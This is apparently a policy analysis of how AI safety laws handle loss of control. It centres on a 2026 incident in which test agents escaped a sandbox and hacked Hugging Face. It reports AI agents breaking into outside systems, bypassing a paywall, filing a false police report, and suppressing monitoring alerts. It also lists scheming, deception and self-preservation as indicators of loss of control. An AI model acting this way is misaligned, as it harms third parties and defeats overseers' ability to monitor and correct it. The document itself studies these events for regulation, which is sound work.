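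### More escapes come to light

OpenAI disclosed another escape that July, a day before it announced the attack on Hugging Face. A different unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Days later, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems. Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

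More incidents followed in the autumn. Four advocacy groups list several in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit they filed on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They allege that OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico and got into an Australian government healthcare database. They also allege that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and that Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to reach vote count data from Georgia.

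SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report these incidents unless somebody was injured or the model deceived the developer. This is true both of getting around a paywall, which is a minor offence at most, and of breaching a health database, which could expose thousands of patients.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for rules requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it hadn't supported until Governor Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls this the first such request from a major AI developer.

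OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, mainly because nobody was injured. The law's coverage of unreleased models, which OpenAI presented as the gap, was only part of the problem. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already covers developing a model as well as deploying it, and the law's list of reportable incidents isn't limited to released models. Extending the law to training would not have made the attack reportable, but using OpenAI's definition of an incident might have, because it doesn't require an injury.

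The definition is also narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the takeover of the wiki, which doesn't seem to have exposed anything confidential. It also wouldn't cover an agent that rents a server and copies its own weights there, since the agent wouldn't have to break into anyone else's systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly has thresholds for hacking but none for replication.

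Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argued that the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI itself had told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

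The suspicion is less convincing for start-ups, because SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds already exempt them from most or all of its duties. A new monitoring rule would affect small companies only if the legislature also lowered these thresholds. The rule could still hurt a large developer that has less money than OpenAI to spend on security. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes Kimura as accepting that the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

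Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny" given how the company behaved at the time. But he welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and lawmakers don't appear to have passed an amendment before the session ended. In September, Newsom's office answered critics by saying SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but did not cite any update.

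Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September he was also arguing that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because SB 1047's reporting rule applied when the risk of critical harm increased, whether or not anyone was injured. Hundreds of agents cooperated to hack a company that nobody had told them to attack, which is fairly strong evidence that the risk had increased.

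### Other states step in

Attorneys general from 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI about the attack. They demanded that the company preserve all relevant documents, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. They said OpenAI might have violated state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

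The Pennsylvania announcement misleadingly describes the experimental model as "released", when OpenAI was still testing it internally. The mistake could matter legally because consumer protection laws usually deal with what a company sells and what it tells its customers, and they apply less clearly to an internal test.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal bases in its title. One is the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, which is roughly something that harms a whole community or a large number of people.

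The unfair competition claim is largely about OpenAI's promises. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He says it instead removed their safeguards and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

The nuisance claim is about danger to everyone else. Bonta argues that anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer now has to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments. This claim may be harder to win because the known victims are a limited number of organisations. The state will have to persuade the court that the risk to the wider public is already serious enough to count as a nuisance.

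Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That would go further than SB 53, under which the state can seek at most $1 million per violation.

The complaint dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This is a sensible legal strategy because, in a case about a company carelessly testing dangerous software, the state doesn't have to prove that a model evaded control in SB 53's sense or that anybody was injured.

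The complaint's title and opening allegations do not mention SB 53. The law could still be relevant, because California prosecutors can use the unfair competition law against business practices that violate other statutes. Bonta says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards, and SB 53 has rules on developers breaking their frameworks and making misleading statements.

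In the framework it published for SB 53, OpenAI says it runs models in sandboxes that by default restrict what the models can send out. To bring a claim based on that promise, the state would have to show that it covered an internal test and that OpenAI broke it. The state would avoid most of that argument by bringing a claim under the general laws.

In February, a watchdog group had alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) wrote that the case might become the law's first test. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

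### "Over 80 times"

Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening pages don't define loss of control, so some cases could be as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, while others might involve an agent that briefly went beyond its permissions. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

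OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said it had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office. Boone does not quote a direct response to the figure of 80.

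Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

Another of Bonta's allegations is closer to SB 53's wording. He says OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would have had to report this to the state if the agents did it by deceiving OpenAI during ordinary work, where the exception for evaluations doesn't apply, and if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

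### A definition without a matching trigger

Whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack depends much more on a law's reporting conditions than on whether the law mentions loss of control. The table shows how the main texts would have applied to the attack if each had been in force and had covered OpenAI.

| Text | Would OpenAI have had to report the attack? |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Probably, because the attack increased the risk of critical harm |
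| SB 53, July 2025 version | Probably, as loss of control that damaged property, or as deception |
| SB 53, final version | No, according to the state, though deception is arguable |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as SB 53 |
| EU Code | Perhaps, if it covers models in testing and the breach caused enough harm |
| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | Probably not, unless as deception |
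| FRONTIER Act | Very likely, as loss of control |

SB 53's definition of catastrophe has a separate category for evading control, but the July 2026 escape led to no report under that law. It would probably have led to one under SB 1047, which had no such category. In SB 53, the category mainly affects what companies have to plan for and describe in their frameworks. That may make them more careful, but it doesn't ensure that the state learns when a plan has failed.

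California seems to have learned about the 80 cases only because the attorney general investigated after a victim went public. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the state would have learned nothing new through SB 53.

Requiring a report on every loss of control would also have drawbacks. If one developer has had more than 80 cases in testing, the whole industry could send the state hundreds of reports a year, many about trivial events. The Office of Emergency Services is right that not every incident needs to be reported to it. But a legislature can exclude trivial events without making injury a condition for reporting. For example, it could require a report whenever an agent enters someone else's systems without permission. To cover self-replication as well, it would have to require reports of unauthorised copies of an agent on machines outside the developer's control.

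Even a well-designed reporting trigger works only if the developer notices what its agents are doing. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring could comply fully and still report very little. A duty to monitor models during training and testing, as OpenAI proposed in August, would help only if the developer also had to report what it found.

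## Why did governments keep the language, and were they right to?

Governments kept self-replication and loss of control in their texts mainly because laws and company safety policies serve different purposes. OpenAI selects a few risks that it thinks it understands well enough to prepare for, while lawmakers set duties for every large developer, including those with no safety policy. Some of the wording also predates the developers' changes. Governments had good reasons to name loss of control. The case for naming self-replication as well is weaker, and the EU Code's compromise of treating it as one possible cause of loss of control is about right.

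### Was it just delay?

Laws take a long time to pass, so they often reflect the worries of a year or two earlier. This explains recital 110 of the AI Act well, because EU lawmakers adopted the Act before Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI removed a replication threshold.

Delay doesn't explain why the later texts kept the language. The drafters of the EU Code finished in July 2025, three months after the last of the three companies made its change, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. The Code's drafters also reorganised their list of risks between the first and last versions, and California's legislators rewrote much of SB 53 over the summer but barely changed the phrase about evading control.

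The experts advising California also became more worried between March and June 2025. ARI, an advocacy group in Washington, quotes their final report from June, which says the evidence for "loss of control concerns" had grown since the March draft. OpenAI downgraded replication in April, between the two versions. The two judgements are compatible, because OpenAI objected to the state of the threat models and didn't deny the risk. But the final report gave California lawmakers a recent reason to keep the subject in SB 53.

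### OpenAI's tests and the Code's

OpenAI and the Code's drafters also used different rules to decide which risks to include. OpenAI makes a capability a tracked category if the risk meets all five of its criteria, which are partly based on Meta's framework. The Code lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk, which repeat the AI Act's definition, and six contributing ones that a risk may have to varying degrees. Signatories use these characteristics to look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones. The table applies both sets of tests to self-replication.

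| Test | What it requires | Does self-replication pass? |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's criteria** | | |
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Doubtful, given how OpenAI defines replication |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly; tests exist, but making a copy isn't the dangerous step |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in severe harm | Depends on what the copies do |
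| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 | Yes, for a program that pays its own way and adapts |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or can't feasibly remedy | Yes, if nobody can find the copies |
| **The Code's essential characteristics** | | |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | The risk comes from abilities at the level of the most advanced models | Mostly no for copying, more so for surviving |
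| Significant impact on the EU market | Wide reach, or harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Depends on what the copies do |
| Spreads along the value chain | Effects pass from the provider to other businesses and their customers | Probably, if copies run in customers' systems |
| **The Code's contributing characteristics** | | |
| Depends on capability | Grows as models improve | Yes |
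| Depends on reach | Grows as more people use the model | Yes, since each account is another opportunity |
| High velocity | Can outpace the response | Yes |
| Compounding or cascading | Can set off other risks | Yes |
| Hard to reverse | Takes extraordinary effort to undo, or is permanent | Yes, if the copies are hidden |
| Asymmetric | A few actors or events cause disproportionate harm | Yes, since one escape may be enough |

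OpenAI's downgrade of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) depends heavily on its narrow definition of the term, which excludes harm that a model does through tracked capabilities such as hacking. It is hard to think of a convincing way for what remains to cause harm that OpenAI would class as severe. If OpenAI also counted agents that spread by breaking into servers, replication would pass the tests of plausibility and severity much more easily.

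OpenAI never published a comparison like this one. It called self-improvement plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, but said only that the threat models for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) weren't mature enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' voluntary safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and noted that OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including risks but don't explain why the excluded risks fail to meet them.

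Self-replication fits the Code's contributing characteristics well but the first essential one badly, since copying takes only ordinary computer skills. So neither the Code nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework clearly gives self-replication its own category. They differ on the broader risk of loss of control, which is a compulsory category under the Code but not a tracked category in the Framework.

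OpenAI and the Code's drafters also respond differently to uncertainty. OpenAI waits until a threat model is mature before giving a risk full scrutiny, while the Code requires signatories to write scenarios for loss of control even if no one has a mature theory of it.

### A company's priorities and a government's

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses five criteria to identify what is "a priority for us to prepare in advance". That is a reasonable way for one company to allocate its own staff and computing power, but OpenAI never meant the criteria to cover everything that other developers or the public should worry about.

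OpenAI's other changes in April 2025 help to test this explanation. Besides downgrading replication, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories and dropped persuasion from the framework. Governments mostly didn't follow these two changes, as they might have if they had a special attachment to self-replication. The Code makes nuclear and radiological weapons and harmful manipulation compulsory risk categories. SB 53 covers the weapons but not manipulation.

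OpenAI's reasons for those two changes make more sense for a company than for a government. It wrote that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. But governments run those classified settings, and finding society-wide solutions is a large part of their job.

A law also has to cover companies that have promised nothing. Stelling and colleagues list six developers, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework and hadn't done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised a framework nor published one. Mistral signed the EU Code, so it must assess loss of control for any of its models with systemic risk. OpenAI's removal of its own replication threshold makes no difference to a company in that position.

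Laws are also hard to amend, which gives lawmakers a reason to include a risk that may only matter later. This reason fits the EU's AI Act and the bills in Congress better than it fits SB 53, which is easier to amend. ARI points out that amending a federal law can take years even when people generally agree on the change, whereas California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. SB 53 also requires an annual report to the legislature recommending changes to its key definitions. California could therefore have left out evading control and added it later.

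### The same experts

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter. Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects and on the report behind SB 53. A sceptic could conclude that a small circle of scientists put their own worries into several official texts, which then cited one another.

Because of this overlap, agreement between the Safety Report, the Code and SB 53 shouldn't count as three separate findings. But the overlap doesn't show that Bengio or anyone else kept self-replication in the Code. Recital 110 already contained the phrase, so drafters explaining how to comply with the Act would have needed a reason to leave it out. Many other experts and stakeholders also shaped the Code. If a few people had been determined to promote self-replication as a danger, they might have given it more prominence than one place in a list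 of eight causes and a shared entry in an appendix.

Shared authorship also can't explain the texts that this group didn't write, such as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and China's framework. Agreement among developers about what to track isn't fully independent either, because OpenAI took its reports on capabilities and safeguards from Anthropic's policy and adapted Meta's criteria.

Delay explains why recital 110 kept the language, and copying between states explains why New York's amended law did. The best explanation for the Code and SB 53 is that laws and company policies have different purposes, because this also explains why the drafters kept risks unrelated to replication.

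### Do lists in law age badly?

It is still unclear whether governments were right to keep the language. One objection is that AI changes faster than legislation, so a list of risks written in 2025 will soon be out of date, and companies will go through it without thinking. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* leaves open whether developers' transparency reports under SB 53 will contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate", and whether regulators can keep up with models that change every month.

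Company lists also become outdated, though. In August 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023, and that models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it described. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

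OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a critical level of capability. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

But OpenAI acted before it had finished rewriting anything. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. On 7 August, when it decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it added a requirement to monitor the model whenever it used tools. No legislature could have done all that in a month, so detailed safeguards are better left to documents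 that a company or regulator can change quickly.

That is an argument for keeping detail out of the statute, and "loss of control" isn't very detailed. The phrase names an outcome, so it doesn't become obsolete when agents find a new way to escape. "Self-replication" becomes outdated sooner because it names one route. In 2023 a model that could install a copy of itself on another machine would have been alarming, but by early 2025 quite a few systems could do it on request in a prepared environment. The Code's lists partly deal with this because they are non-exhaustive.

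Companies' own lists are mostly less open than that. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the other four scored 10%. OpenAI's 2023 framework set up a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but the researchers scored its 2025 version no higher than its competitors' on this.

The worry about boilerplate is harder to answer. OpenAI's compliance framework, for example, defines its tiers for loss of control without numbers and omits self-replication. A company can write a competent page on a risk it is required to cover without learning anything about its own models. The evidence required by the Code should make this harder, but only if the AI Office reads the reports critically and sends back the weak ones.

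### Do voluntary lists shrink unnoticed?

Supporters of legislation argue that a company can quietly drop a risk from its own policy when that risk becomes inconvenient. The best evidence on this comes from Stelling and colleagues, who scored each framework from 0 to 100% against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for identifying risks and for treating them, which means having safeguards and checking that they work.

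| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Treating risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% |
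| Median | 18% | 16% | 21% |

A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so a lack of known good practices only partly explains the low scores.

Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI scored highest at 30%, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. The researchers found that the frameworks mostly described research directions instead of concrete measures. For example, Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches for models at its highest misalignment level, but did not say what those approaches were or when they might be ready.

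These scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues credited companies for the commitments in their frameworks but didn't assess whether the frameworks would work or whether the companies do more in private. They describe their benchmark as aspirational. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42 write the framework that came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the compliance framework the company published that December or its rewritten 2026 policy.

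One of the scores also shows that naming a risk can mean little. OpenAI got the highest mark for coverage of known risks, 63%, partly because it divides autonomy into subcategories that include autonomous replication. The researchers call these subcategories "tracked", but OpenAI calls them research categories, so it earned credit for listing a risk it had just stopped tracking.

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of the frameworks of xAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies that revised theirs during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. It had also removed specific capability thresholds that were in its draft, and the researchers report that its Grok 4 model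 exceeded the ones for hacking.

Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed figures from some of its thresholds. It also began allowing itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with what competitors had already released. The researchers point out that some changes like these may reflect learning, or may not affect what a company does internally. But outsiders can't tell whether a change is an improvement or a retreat without a change log that gives reasons.

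OpenAI's 2025 changes did not go unnoticed. OpenAI included a change log in its framework and briefly explained why it moved each category. The day after the framework's release, Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported in Fortune that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to that decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that OpenAI isn't "off the hook" just because persuasion also needs a response from society. In 2026, Anthropic also explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral promise to pause.

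The public can notice changes at the most prominent companies. It noticed the removal of persuasion more than that of replication, perhaps because disinformation is easier to write a headline about, but the attention didn't bring either category back. The advantage of a legal list is that the company can't edit it. OpenAI could remove persuasion from its own framework in a day, but it still had to cover harmful manipulation in its compliance framework because the Code required it.

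### Is loss of control too speculative or too vague?

Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves autonomy and self-replication out of its framework. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere considers the methods for studying these risks immature and says the studies often lack clear theoretical threat models. The Chamber of Progress objected to SB 53's wording on similar grounds, arguing that a legislature that regulates every abstract risk will waste companies' time and distract them from harms already happening.

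The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, has published one of the more practical replies, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The paper compares AI with aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where complicated systems have behaved in ways their operators couldn't stop in time. It treats loss of control as an established engineering problem that becomes more acute as systems act more independently.

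They then borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts first agree on indicators, meaning behaviour that would suggest a threat is developing, and then look for indications, meaning documented cases of it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators for AI:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave;
- manipulating people, or working with other AI systems to get around human control;
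- deception;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or replacement;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- competently pursuing a goal that its developers didn't intend;
- drifting away from its intended behaviour over time.

Self-replication isn't on this list either. A model that copied itself to avoid being replaced would show self-preservation, and if it rented a server for the copy without permission, it would also show unauthorised acquisition of resources. A model that copied itself at an engineer's request would show neither. The indicators therefore distinguish unauthorised copying, which is the kind that matters.

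The evidence is graded on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm. Level 5 means controls have failed and corrective measures don't work.

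They wrote this five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack doesn't fit the scale neatly. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but the agents also broke into another company's servers and disguised some of their commands, which suggests level 4. The scale is based on the assumption that what a model does in testing has no effects outside the test, which the AI Act's drafters also seem to have assumed. A regulator could fix this by grading incidents by their effects. Even a rough scale is more useful than an argument about whether the whole subject is science fiction.

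The paper is less persuasive on probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. That is surely true if the worst case is a global catastrophe, but the 5% is their threshold for concern, not an estimate of the risk. They also still define loss of control as a "hypothetical state". Their evidence shows that models sometimes deceive people, resist shutdown or exceed their permissions, but not how likely these behaviours are to lead to a disaster.

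The July attack weakens the objection that the risk is speculative, at least for evading control in the ordinary sense. OpenAI doesn't raise that objection. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. They weren't calling for a rule on self-replication, but it would be odd for lawmakers to treat loss of control as too far-fetched to mention when the head of a leading developer gives it as a reason to limit his own products.

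The charge of vagueness is stronger. SB 53 doesn't define evading control, and the Hawley-Blumenthal definition is far too broad. Lawmakers could fix these drafting faults without dropping the subject. The EU Code's definition is imperfect, but it describes something a company can test.

### Do other thresholds already cover replication?

Someone who accepts that escape is a real risk might still see no need to name replication separately. A model that can escape by breaking into servers should reach a hacking threshold first, and one that can improve itself should reach an AI research threshold. OpenAI seems to assume something like this when it excludes tracked capabilities from its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA).

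The events of summer 2026 partly support this. Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that AI safety experts thought the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policy called for a temporary halt. OpenAI slowed its training, partly because of its cybersecurity threshold. A replication threshold would have added little, since no agent is known to have copied itself.

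The coverage is uneven, though. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on an online forum about AI risk, observed that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. In OpenAI's table of tracked categories, a model with high capability in cybersecurity needs those safeguards before large-scale use inside the company, while one with high capability in self-improvement needs only stronger security, such as better protection for its weights. OpenAI's entry on long-range autonomy could require a report on misalignment in either case, but only as a "potential" response.

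A model could be excellent at AI research, good at managing cloud accounts and poor at hacking. OpenAI would protect the model's weights from theft, but the table wouldn't require safeguards against the model misusing access it already has. An agent with permission to read its own weights and rent servers wouldn't need to hack anything to copy itself.

OpenAI will probably not have such a model often, because its strongest models are now also strong at hacking and Astra already has the strictest safeguards. The objection is therefore mostly right for OpenAI in late 2026. It is less convincing for other developers, which may set their hacking thresholds higher or deliberately train a model to be bad at hacking while leaving its other computer skills intact. A law has to cover those developers too, which is a good reason for it to name loss of control. It is only a modest reason to name replication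 separately, since a properly done assessment of loss of control should catch the same model.

### Does disclosure change anything without verification?

ARI makes the opposite criticism of SB 53, arguing that it names the right risks but does too little about them. The state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also sets no minimum standard, so in ARI's view a company could legally write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Nor does SB 53 require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already in use.

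California's advisers had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", giving the example of tobacco companies, which distorted the public's understanding even though evidence was available. They recommended independent verification, which the final law doesn't require. According to ARI, Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

Voluntary frameworks don't fill the gap. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and seven had no commitment to internal audits. Some developers have since given evaluators such as METR much deeper access, but by agreement and on terms the developers helped set.

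Defenders of SB 53 see disclosure as a first step. Brookings says the law gathers evidence for later rules without halting the development of a valuable technology, and turns years of voluntary promises into enforceable duties. This argument is weaker because the state is not collecting the right evidence. SB 53 did not require a report on the most important incident of its first year.

ARI's proposals are more demanding. It wants third-party audits, government agencies that can set binding standards and update definitions, and legal powers to respond in an emergency. The EU already has versions of some of these, but its enforcement powers are only a few months old, and nobody yet knows how the AI Office will judge a weak assessment of loss of control.

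ARI's criticism doesn't count against naming these risks. If SB 53 didn't mention evading control, an auditor checking a company against the law would have no reason to look at it. Naming the risk also requires a company to address it publicly, and a materially false statement can then break the law. This is useful, but much weaker than requiring companies to show an independent expert that their agents are under control.
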